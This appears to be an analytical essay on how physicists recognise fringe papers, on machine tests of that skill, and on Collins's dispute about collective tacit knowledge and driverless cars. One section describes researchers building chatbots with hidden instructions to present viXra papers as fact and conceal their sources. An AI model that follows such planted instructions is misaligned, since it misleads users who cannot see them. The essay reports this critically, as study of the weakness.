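score(c) = log P(c) + Σ log P(w | c)

Replacing a word that makes up one in 500 of a subject's technical words with one that makes up one in 500,000 lowers a paper's score for that subject by the natural log of 1,000, or about 6.9. A paper that mixes vocabulary from unrelated fields therefore scores badly in every subject. Paul Ginsparg, the physicist who founded arXiv, noticed that the papers his program could not assign to a subject were often fringe science.

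The second filter ignores technical words and looks at how often a paper uses the most common ones, such as "the" and "of". Physicists who have read and written many papers in a field use these words in characteristic proportions that outsiders don't match. The program learned how physicists write from their papers, without being taught what crackpot writing looks like. Ginsparg told Reyes-Galindo that he had inadvertently built "The Holy Grail of Crackpot Filtering".

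*A note concerning Primary Source Knowledge* (Collins, Ginsparg and Reyes-Galindo, 2017) reports that arXiv received 55,667 physics papers in the year from July 2014 and its moderators rejected 537. The filters had flagged 88% of the rejected papers, not counting those they could not process, such as very short ones. They had also flagged 91% of the papers that moderators moved to "general physics", a low-status category for papers that no specialist group wants, and they would have flagged Clapham's paper.

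The 88% overstates the share of bad papers that the filters catch, because arXiv generally posts unflagged papers without further review. Moderators therefore seldom had a chance to reject a bad paper that the filters missed, and without a rejection it didn't count as a miss. The note also omits how many acceptable papers the filters flagged. If they flagged 5% of the 55,130 that moderators accepted, that would be about 2,750 papers, alongside roughly 470 flagged papers that deserved rejection. A flag would then be right about one time in seven, which is good enough for choosing which papers a moderator should look at but not for deciding which to ignore.

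Collins and Reyes-Galindo then chose four published papers that specialists had not taken seriously, although they were technically competent. Ginsparg ran them through the filters, which would have let all four onto the server:

- A 1996 paper by Joseph Weber and a colleague, which linked his detectors' signals to bursts of gamma rays. It would have deserved a Nobel Prize if it had been right. In the late 1990s Collins could not find a single gravitational-wave physicist who had read it.
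- A 1989 paper reporting that detectors in Rome and Maryland had responded together to an exploding star seen in 1987.
- A 2015 paper by a respected theorist about the Casimir effect, a tiny force between metal surfaces placed very close together. It returned to a dispute that most of the field had abandoned without settling. An expert described the reaction to such papers as "oh no, not this again!"
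- A 1978 paper on the pressure of sound waves, which Reyes-Galindo had once cited in good faith. A referee told him that it belonged to a "silly polemic".

The fourth case rests on one referee's opinion, and some physicists still thought highly of the work in the third. The filters also looked only at words, without checking calculations, looking up authors or counting citations, so their failure is little evidence of what a stronger reader could do with the same texts. For example, the 1989 paper states that its signals would require the complete conversion of 2,400 solar masses into gravitational waves, but the star that exploded had about 20. A language model could notice that without knowing the reputations of the people involved.

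Weber's paper is harder. It looks sound, and the reason for skipping it is that physicists had stopped believing his detections twenty years earlier.

### Past its sell-by date

Primary source knowledge, which an outsider gains by reading research papers, can mislead because readers can't tell from a paper whether specialists take it seriously. Physicists say that an idea is past its sell-by date when the field has given it a fair hearing and moved on, though they may never have refuted every version of it. A determined supporter can always question some assumption behind a refutation, so papers continue to appear after the argument is over, and the question still looks open to an outsider.

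Physicists published formal refutations when Weber's claims about the sensitivity of his detectors threatened LIGO's funding, and neutrino physicists examined one of his later theories before rejecting it. But by 1996, physicists had lost patience with him. Similarly, one of the theorists who ignored Clapham had read papers against relativity for years before stopping in the mid-1990s.

Mistaking fringe papers for evidence of a live scientific controversy can kill people. In 1999 South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, was under pressure to provide antiretroviral drugs to pregnant women with HIV to reduce the risk of their babies being infected. He told parliament that a large scientific literature contained claims that one of these drugs, AZT, was dangerous, and urged members to read it on the internet. The literature existed, and some of it was by scientists who had once led the field. But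 specialists hardly disagreed about short courses for pregnant women, and the only real controversy had been about long-term treatment. Collins and colleagues repeat an estimate of 10,000 avoidable deaths.

Collins thinks Mbeki could legitimately have refused the drugs on political grounds, such as cost or dependence on Western companies, if he had said those were his reasons. But he could not judge the science from the papers. A careful reader might still have noticed that many of the alarming papers concerned a different treatment, but would have had to know that the difference mattered.

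### Judgment in closed groups

Collins and Thorne use the 2010 survey to argue that language models cannot make these judgments as scientists do. They say the reasons in the list are almost entirely tacit, and that scientists acquire them mostly in closed conversations that models have no access to. In their view, a model might imitate the result from statistics of written text, but it would not understand why the physicists judged as they did.

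The survey supports only the first part of this argument. Ten physicists dismissed a competent-looking paper without studying it, and they gave mostly social reasons. The survey did not cover where they had learned to judge papers this way, so the claim about conversation comes from Collins's decades among physicists. Collins and Thorne did not report giving Clapham's paper to a model and asking whether it deserved an afternoon of a LIGO physicist's time. That would have been the obvious experiment, though by 2026 a model might have been trained on Collins's own discussion of the paper.

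Collins and Thorne did ask a panel of models, in April 2025, whether vaccines cause autism. They count 18 models but list 19 answers, all of them no. Most of the answers mentioned Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper, which started the scare, and its exposure or retraction. Collins and Thorne attribute these answers to the settled written record, perhaps with some correction by hand.

This is probably right, and it makes the question a weak test of judgment, since few scientific errors are as famous. The result does show that a model can learn that a claim is no longer accepted once enough people have written so, even if the paper is still being cited. By August 2015 Google Scholar listed 2,142 citations of Wakefield's paper, more than 30 of them from that year. A simple count would have made the paper look important, but models learn from what people wrote when they cited it.

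Collins and Thorne planned to keep asking the same question, because the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr, had announced a large research effort on autism that would consider vaccines. If papers from that effort changed the models' answers but not specialists' minds, that would be much better evidence for their argument than the first round.

### Ten fringe papers and a chatbot

In November 2025 Collins and colleagues, the team that asked models about the breathing wave, built two chatbots that presented fringe physics as fact. They used a ChatGPT feature that lets anyone give the model documents and instructions without retraining it. The documents came from viXra, a server for papers outside the mainstream. One chatbot received ten papers about gravitational waves. The other received ten about the fine-structure constant, a number close to 1/137 that sets the strength of the electromagnetic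 force and that no accepted theory predicts.

Each chatbot had instructions to treat its papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that would lead back to viXra. Choosing the papers took about ten hours for each subject. Two physicists then marked the answers out of ten. On six questions about gravitational waves, ordinary ChatGPT averaged 7.9 and the altered version 1.4. On the fine-structure constant, ordinary ChatGPT averaged 7.8 and the altered version got mostly zeros.

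The wrong answers are fluent and full of detail. Asked whether the fine-structure constant α has any connection with the golden ratio φ (about 1.618), the chatbot offered this formula:

1/α = 360/φ² − 2/φ³ + 1/(3φ)⁵ ≈ 137.0359992

The formula agrees with the measured value to about ten digits, but its author was free to choose the six whole numbers in it. If the first can be anything up to 400 and the others anything up to 30, there are 400 × 30⁵, or about ten billion, formulas of this shape. Someone who searches through enough of them, and through similar ones built on π or e, can expect to come very close to the measured value by luck.

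Collins and colleagues write that the non-physicists among them could not have told the good answers from the bad. Careful reading would have helped a little. For example, in one answer the chatbot described its formulas as "independent but mutually consistent" but included a model that gives 136.85.

The demonstration is a limited test of judgment because the model was told to answer only from these ten papers and to treat them as true. A physicist with the same instructions would have given similar answers and deserved similar marks. Ordinary ChatGPT, without those instructions, mostly followed the mainstream, so its training had given it some ability to tell mainstream from fringe physics, at least on questions this basic. The team could have measured that ability by giving the model the same ten papers mixed with ten from arXiv, without saying which to trust.

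The demonstration is better evidence of how easily someone can override a model's judgment. It needed no programming or access to the training data, and a person who came across such a chatbot would not see the instructions behind it. Collins and colleagues call this "malignment".

### Retracted papers and pseudoscience

Two tests from 2026 deal more directly with discredited work. For *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) selected 161 articles that journals had retracted before October 2023 and that had attracted a lot of attention on social media. He gave the titles and abstracts to three models without internet access and asked whether each article had been retracted.

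| Model | Retracted articles it recognised, out of 161 |
|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 29 (18%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 (16%) |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 (12%) |

The models recognised few of the retracted articles, but all three recognised the same 14, when chance would have produced about one such article at most. They also hardly ever called a sound article retracted. They had evidently learned about some retractions and not others. They often justified a wrong answer on the grounds that the abstract did not mention a retraction, as if the question were only about the text they had been given.

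Retraction is about as explicit as scientific disapproval gets, since the journal publishes a notice, yet the models Thelwall tested missed most cases. A model that fails to recognise a fringe paper may therefore have read the relevant criticism without connecting it to the paper, so the failure is not necessarily due to a lack of conversation with physicists. Searching would fix most of this for retractions, but Thelwall did not test models that could search.

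He also asked the models to look for clear errors in how ordinary articles designed or applied their methods. Depending on the model and journal, they reported such errors in 58% to nearly 100% of the articles they gave a verdict on. Some of these errors were trivial and others did not exist. A model that finds errors in almost every article cannot use them to decide which articles to skip.

*PseudoBench* (2026) gave 200 pseudoscientific claims, with supposed evidence, to seven research agents, systems that carry out a project from experiments to the written report. Even the most resistant agent resisted only 27.4% of the time, and the agents had most trouble with claims that closely resembled real science. The score measures what agents will agree to write more than what they know. As with the request for a paper on the impossible neutron star, an agent could recognise nonsense and still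 write the report, and a journal would receive the report whether or not the agent had recognised it.

### Silence as evidence

If specialists ignore a paper, it gets few citations, and a program can look for that. By August 2015 Weber's 1996 paper had eight citations on Google Scholar. Three were Collins's discussions of how physicists had ignored it, one was by a journalist and one was by Weber's wife, the astronomer Virginia Trimble. Only the other three were ordinary citations, although the paper's claim would have transformed the field if correct.

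A lack of citations alone is weak evidence that a paper is fringe. In high-energy physics, between 6% and 11% of published papers on arXiv have no citations apart from their authors' own, and most of those are merely dull. A lack of citations is more informative when a paper claims something important. Suppose specialists ignore 80% of discredited claims to a great discovery but only 1% of credible ones. Being ignored would then make the odds that such a claim is discredited 80 times higher. A text-trained model can judge how important a claim would be if it were true, so it could combine that judgment with the citation count.

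The method would have worked for Weber's paper, but not for the paper on sound, which other authors have cited steadily for decades, or for Clapham's, which was new when Collins circulated it. Citations take years to accumulate, and a scientist has to judge a paper sooner than that.

Clapham's record did include one early warning, however. He had posted more than 50 papers on arXiv, and the latest 40 were all in general physics. The server doesn't label this category as low-status, and an outsider would take it for an ordinary subject heading. But physicists discuss its low status openly on blogs and forums. Reyes-Galindo quotes a comment that it is for "papers that no serious physicist would read". So at least some of what physicists tell one another about whom to ignore is already in writing, and a model can learn from it.

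### Recording the conversation

Research groups have begun to keep more of their informal talk. In *AquiLLM*, Stark, Saikrishnan and colleagues (2026) describe a system they run with an astrophysics group in Los Angeles. It stores papers, recordings and other material on computers the researchers control, and a language model searches this material to answer questions. Groups can add written instructions on how they work, such as their standards for plots, which the model reads before it answers.

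In an earlier evaluation, five astronomers judged 141 of its answers, drawn from 31 documents. It did best on questions of fact and interpretation and worst on comparisons that required evidence from several documents. Stark and colleagues have not yet tested it on meeting minutes or chat messages, so nobody knows whether it captures the knowledge it was built to capture. Judging that an idea is outdated probably resembles the comparisons, because the evidence is scattered through years of passing remarks.

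None of the ten physicists had heard of Clapham's paper, so even a transcript of all their meetings would presumably not have mentioned it. A model trained on that transcript would have had to learn their general attitude to attacks on relativity from what they said about other papers, and physicists may rarely discuss a subject they gave up on decades ago.

Collins and Thorne still find the idea promising as an experiment. They imagine exposing a model to gravitational-wave physicists' conversations, as Collins was, and suggest that researchers could vary this exposure in ways that would be unethical with people. This would test their claim about conversation. If a model with transcripts of the conversations judged new fringe papers no better than one with only the literature, conversation would matter less than they think.

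### The outsiders who were right

Like a program trained on radiologists' opinions, a model that copied the physicists would learn the mistakes they share. Two of the ten raised this themselves, and one mentioned the risk of "missing an unknown Einstein". The filters on arXiv can make such mistakes harder to correct, because Ginsparg's program learns partly from the moderators' decisions and the moderators see its results. Moderators have instructions to accept a paper when in doubt, and one recalled rejecting no more than about five in ten years. But having a paper moved to general physics can hurt an unorthodox author's reputation. Reyes-Galindo showed one such paper to a scientist who knew its methods. The scientist did not think its author was a crank, but said one of the diagrams would make physicists think so.

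*The Ecology of Fringe Science and its Bearing on Policy* (Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo, 2016) gives the best example of a field that physicists wrongly dismissed. For a long time they did not consider the foundations of quantum theory, the questions of what the theory implies about the world, to be respectable physics. Journals discounted or wrongly rejected work by David Bohm, among others. In 1975 a group in Berkeley, most of them working physicists, began meeting to discuss these questions. One member, John Clauser, shared the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics for experiments on them. The historian David Kaiser has argued that work from this circle helped lead to quantum computing and quantum cryptography. Several British universities now have large groups in the field.

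The Berkeley group also applied quantum theory to telepathy and to "remote viewing", the supposed ability to see distant places by thought. A rule based on an author's associates would have treated all of this work alike. A model trained in 1975 to skip whatever physicists skipped would have ignored the foundations of quantum theory as well as telepathy.

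## Driving in traffic and the dispute over collective tacit knowledge

Harry Collins thinks that people acquire a community's sense of what to ignore, such as physicists' sense of which papers are fringe, only by living in that community. He calls such knowledge collective, and his plainest example is riding a bicycle in traffic. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he argues that gyroscopes and feedback systems can keep a bicycle upright but can't negotiate a busy junction. The rider has to catch a driver's eye to secure safe passage without provoking him, and how to do this differs between Amsterdam, New York and Delhi.

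### Two kinds of action

Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch coined a pair of terms for this difference. A mimeomorphic action, such as a soldier's salute, involves the same behaviour every time, so anyone who copies the movements reproduces the action. A polimorphic action calls for different behaviour in different social settings, so copying one instance usually fails. Collins's example is keeping the right distance from a stranger on the pavement. The right distance in a noon crowd is wrong on an empty street at night, and it also depends on the country and on the sex of the two people.

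Collins illustrates the difference with an episode of *Star Trek* in which the android Data watches a dance once and repeats it perfectly, which Collins finds believable. Data then improvises just as well. Collins objects that a fast brain doesn't help with improvising, because only someone who knows the dancers' current tastes can tell an inventive step from a foolish one.

Learning to drive has the same two parts. Changing gear is much the same everywhere, and engineers have automated it, but Collins says nobody has made an automatic "scenariobox" for traffic. In China in 2005, his driver saved a few hundred metres by crossing to the wrong side of an elevated highway and leaving by an entry ramp. The oncoming cars passed on either side, and the Chinese passengers thought nothing of it. Collins sums up the custom as giving way to whatever is already there. He says Italian drivers also rely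 on one another to cope with surprises, while British and American drivers expect everyone to keep to the rules and get angry when someone doesn't. He says such summaries are not instructions, since "collective responsibility" fits both China and Italy, yet Chinese driving habits would not work in Italy.

His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The right way to drive depends on the place, the time and what other road users expect.
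2. No description captures this, because a rule such as "don't pull out too close" needs more rules to say what counts as too close here.
3. The conventions change, so any list of them goes out of date.
4. People keep up by taking part in society, and nobody understands how they do it.
5. Until somebody does, polimorphic actions will remain beyond machines "for now and the foreseeable future".

The last step is a claim about what people knew in 2010, not a proof of impossibility. Collins put it more strongly in a New Scientist article that year, calling the conventions of traffic "unknowable to any entity but humans" (quoted on the blog Knowledge Problem, 2010).

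Collins considered one way round the third step, a table listing every sensible question in English with a suitable reply. If question and reply have 100 characters each, and a keyboard offers about 100 characters, there are 100²⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, possible strings to sort through. He set that difficulty aside and argued that even a finished table would hold only the language of one moment. Somebody could keep it up to date, but then the social understanding would belong to this "attendant", who would be controlling the machine's replies.

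### Cars with nobody at the wheel

Waymo sells rides in driverless taxis in several American cities, and by the spring of 2025 it was selling more than 250,000 a week. Its cars merge into traffic with human drivers and take turns with them at junctions, which Collins could not imagine a machine doing.

When a car can't interpret a scene, it can request advice from remote staff while it continues to do the driving. In December 2025 a power cut put out many of San Francisco's traffic lights, and some Waymo cars stopped in the road. Waymo explained that its cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop but sometimes sent requests to staff for confirmation, and that these requests had piled up.

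Collins could count these staff as attendants, and drivers at a junction with no lights have to settle matters by looks and small movements. But the car handles most encounters without the staff. Suppose, with invented figures, that it has to work out another road user's intentions five times a mile and asks for help once every 100 miles. The staff then settle one encounter in 500 and the car settles the rest. Engineers who retrain the software are attendants too, and they are harder to discount because they may be the ones who notice when a custom has changed.

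Another defence of Collins is that the roads suit driverless cars. This is partly right, since lanes, lights and traffic law had made much of American driving mimeomorphic long before anyone built a driverless taxi. But people made those changes for human drivers, and San Francisco did not rebuild its streets for Waymo.

Other road users may also help a driverless car get through traffic. Collins (2021), in *The science of artificial intelligence and its critics*, points out that people correct machines without noticing. A calculator converts a height of 69 inches into 175.26 centimetres, and the user reads it as 175, because nobody's height stays constant to a tenth of a millimetre. Collins calls such machines "asymmetrical prostheses". They can stand in for a person because people repair their mistakes, but they can't repair people's mistakes. A driverless car would be one of these if it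 got through junctions mainly because human drivers made allowances for it. Researchers could check by counting how often people give way to the car out of turn, how often it does the same for them, and how often human drivers do so for each other.

Hubert Dreyfus, Collins recalls, said that no computer would beat a grandmaster at chess. One did, by searching through moves instead of seeing the board as a grandmaster does. In 2024 Collins wrote that Dreyfus "was not as wrong as it appears", because Dreyfus had reasoned from what people then knew about chess players and computers. Collins could excuse a failed prediction of his own about traffic in the same way. But if a machine can do a job by other means, the job does not require the abilities people use to do it.

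So the taxis seem to refute the general claim about traffic, at least for American cities. They have not refuted the narrower claim that a machine could not move from San Francisco to the Beijing of 2005 and pick up the local way of driving as a person would.

### Whether anything is shared

The social theorist Stephen Turner doubts that there is any collective tacit knowledge for a machine to lack. In *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013), he argues that a fully social account of how people understand one another explains everything that Collins's collective knowledge is supposed to explain. The reasoning goes back to his *The Social Theory of Practices* (1994). Turner holds that nobody has explained how the same tacit thing could get into many heads. He finds it simpler to suppose that each person forms habits from their own experience, and that other people's reactions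 keep those habits similar enough for everyone to get along.

Two drivers can pass safely at a junction without sharing a rule. One slows down because she believes that the car on her right has priority. The other drives on because he has noticed that people who slow down usually stop.

In his 2010 book, Collins defends the collective by comparing a society to a brain. Brain cells are separate but signal to one another, as people do when they talk, so readers who are "metaphysically bashful" can think of a society as one big neural network. He calls the individual only a "temporary and leaky repository" of the society's knowledge, and says that the language of someone isolated for long enough would go stale. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he compares the social to gravity as Newton conceived it, which nobody can see or touch but which has obvious effects.

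The comparison with a brain is loose. Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, points out that brain cells pass signals on directly, while a person has to put a thought into words or gestures that someone else interprets, often wrongly. Taber also objects to Collins's description of individuals as parasites on society, since society would be nothing without individuals.

The stale language does not decide between Collins and Turner either, because habits would also drift if nobody reacted to them. The taxis fit Turner's account a little better, because a car that can drive among human drivers has habits that work with theirs, although it works nothing like a driver internally. Collins could answer that the car's makers took those habits from records of human driving, and so from the collective.

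### Showing instead of telling

Neil Gascoigne and Tim Thornton argue in *Tacit Knowledge* (2013) that people can articulate tacit knowledge in context by demonstrating it. A driving instructor, for example, says "you do it like this" while edging into traffic, and the action shows what "this" means. The knowledge remains tacit because the words, like the boxer's "this is how", mean little on their own.

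In *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, Thornton responds to Collins's earlier argument that no rule is ever complete. Someone told to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 by adding 2 might write 82, 822, 8222, which is adding a 2 in one sense. Since everybody still knows how to go on, Collins concluded that tacit knowledge must fill the gap. Thornton replies, following the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, that people aren't in doubt about a rule just because it could be misread. A teacher who gives examples is not holding back some further part of the meaning. Wittgenstein wrote, "Every explanation which I can give myself I give to him too."

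Collins's view of driving suggests that a demonstration at one junction in Rome shows a learner only what to do there and then. The learner still has to recognise which other occasions call for the same thing, and the custom may change. Collins thinks only experience of a place can teach this. The difficulty is real, but the physics students Kuhn described had it too, and they overcame it by working through more examples.

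Both sides would expect a text-trained model to learn little from a transcript of the lesson. They differ over a system with cameras, which would also record how the car moves. If Gascoigne and Thornton are right, a good set of demonstrations could convey the skill to a learner able to follow them. On Collins's account, the learner would also have to belong to the same society as the people giving the demonstrations.

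### Conceding too much to machines

Charles Lowney, a philosopher in Michael Polanyi's tradition, objects from the other side. Collins allows that relational and somatic tacit knowledge can in principle be made explicit and defends only the collective kind. In *The Rise of the Machine*, Lowney (2026) thinks this forces defenders of human skill to retreat each time machines improve. In Lowney's view, self-driving cars did not disprove Dreyfus's and Collins's claim that the skills they described involve something special, but the two were wrong to define it as whatever machines cannot do.

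Lowney argues, much as Thornton does about the cycling robot, that building a machine that does a task does not make the skill explicit. A complete physical description of a steam engine would not tell anyone whether it was working or broken, because those words refer to what the engine is for. This is even more true of neural networks, since programmers can't easily tell what the layers between input and output are doing. Building a car that learns to drive therefore does not reduce driving to instructions.

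Lowney adds that explaining bodily skill afterwards makes it look more mechanical than it is. A trainer can teach a dog to sit by rewarding it, but if a rabbit runs past, the dog still has "a difficult decision to make". Programmers can likewise add a line of code for each social exception once someone has pointed it out, but Collins does not accept that this captures collective knowledge. Lowney asks why Collins accepts the same approach for bodily knowledge. *When Tacit is Not Tacit Enough* makes a related criticism based on Martin Heidegger's philosophy.

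Collins answered an earlier version of Lowney's criticism by saying that he studies how knowledge passes between people, not what it is like to have it. He also denied that any skill is purely bodily. A martial artist could win by hitting his opponent over the head with a baseball bat, but that would not count as a right move, and what counts is decided collectively. Collins admitted that he had not found the right way to reconcile his wish to study knowledge apart from human experience with his claim that only humans know anything.

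Lowney may well be right that driverless cars do not help explain human skill, but then no machine's success or failure could be evidence against his view. Collins's view is more useful for deciding what to ask of a model, because he predicts which tasks machines will fail at, and those predictions can turn out wrong.

### Machines with the wrong upbringing

Collins has since changed his mind about neural networks. In 2021 he noted that systems trained on the internet had absorbed its racism and sexism, and he called this a triumph for the method because it showed "a capacity for socialisation". He still thought they were a long way from understanding social context. One of his examples was the sentence "The trophy would not fit the suitcase because it was too small". To translate this into French, a program has to know that "it" refers to the suitcase, because the French word for suitcase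 is feminine.

In a postscript he reported that machines were solving about 90% of such puzzles and people nearly all of them, and he attributed the improvement to patches rather than a deep breakthrough. Language models now handle such sentences routinely, although they have never handled the objects described. This is evidence that at least some of what Collins attributed to living in a society could be learned from a larger body of text.

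By 2024 Collins was arguing that neural networks succeed because they come nearer to reproducing socialisation than any earlier kind of AI. The problem is that their socialisation comes from the internet, not from human societies. A child starts in a family, a small and trusting group that consistently calls the same thing by the same name, and Collins speculates that this is how children first learn what truth is. He imagines a newborn who can read and whose only contact is with the internet. He thinks it would form no stable picture of the world, even though it was conscious.

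As a remedy, he suggests bringing up a machine in a family, as researchers once tried to do with the apes Washoe and Nim Chimpsky. The machine would have to understand speech and recognise objects, and he no longer thinks this is beyond future technology. This is a large change from 2010, when he could see no way for a machine to begin to be socialised. On this view, socialisation is a matter of degree, and the question is how much of it a given task requires. Driving seems to have required less than he thought, since Waymo's cars can drive in traffic without such an upbringing.

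### Belonging or more data

*Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) reviews a later book by Collins. According to Baum, the book's central claim is that an AI cannot learn enough by observing and processing data about society and has to take part in it. About a decade earlier, Baum had asked specialists whether an advanced AI would need a body, real or virtual, and most thought that contact by text or voice would probably be enough. Baum suspects they were right, but the survey recorded only their opinions.

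An experiment could do better. Take two copies of a driving system and a city whose customs neither has met. One copy gets only recordings of local drivers. The other drives there, and people hoot at it, wave it through or refuse to let it in. Researchers then count the awkward encounters per 1,000 junctions as each copy's experience grows tenfold. Here are some invented results:

| Hours of experience | Recordings only | Taking part |
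|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 45 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 22 | 10 |

Both copies improve, and the question is where they would stop. If the gains shrink by the same factor at each step, and E₁, E₂ and E₃ are the three counts, the count settles at

E₃ − (E₂ − E₃)² / [(E₁ − E₂) − (E₂ − E₃)]

This gives about 17 for the recordings and 3 for taking part. With such a gap, more recordings of the same sort would never be enough. If both copies were approaching the same level, taking part would only be a faster way to learn. Three points are too few for a firm forecast, so a real study would need more.

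A gap would not yet prove Collins right, because the recordings might lack something the learner needs. If they left out drivers' faces, for example, they would miss the eye contact that he thinks matters, so the researchers should add the faces and see whether the gap closes. A third copy should practise in a simulator, among drivers modelled on the recordings. If it did as well as the copy on the streets, the learner would have needed to act and get a response, as Turner's account of habits suggests, but not to belong to a community.

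In 2021 Collins proposed a different test: whether a machine can, like a child, absorb one culture as readily as another, with little built in beforehand. For driving, researchers could compare how much experience a system and a human newcomer each need in a second city, and then in a third. A British driver who hires a car in Rome is clumsy at first but does not need thousands of hours to get around.

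The case of the attendant needs a separate test, in a city where a custom is changing. Suppose cyclists start using a new hand signal, and the engineers keep giving the system ordinary street recordings without labelling the signal or telling it that anything has changed. If the system begins to respond correctly, no attendant will have supplied the knowledge. If it keeps misreading cyclists until an engineer notices and labels the examples, Collins could fairly say that the engineer, not the system, was keeping up with society.
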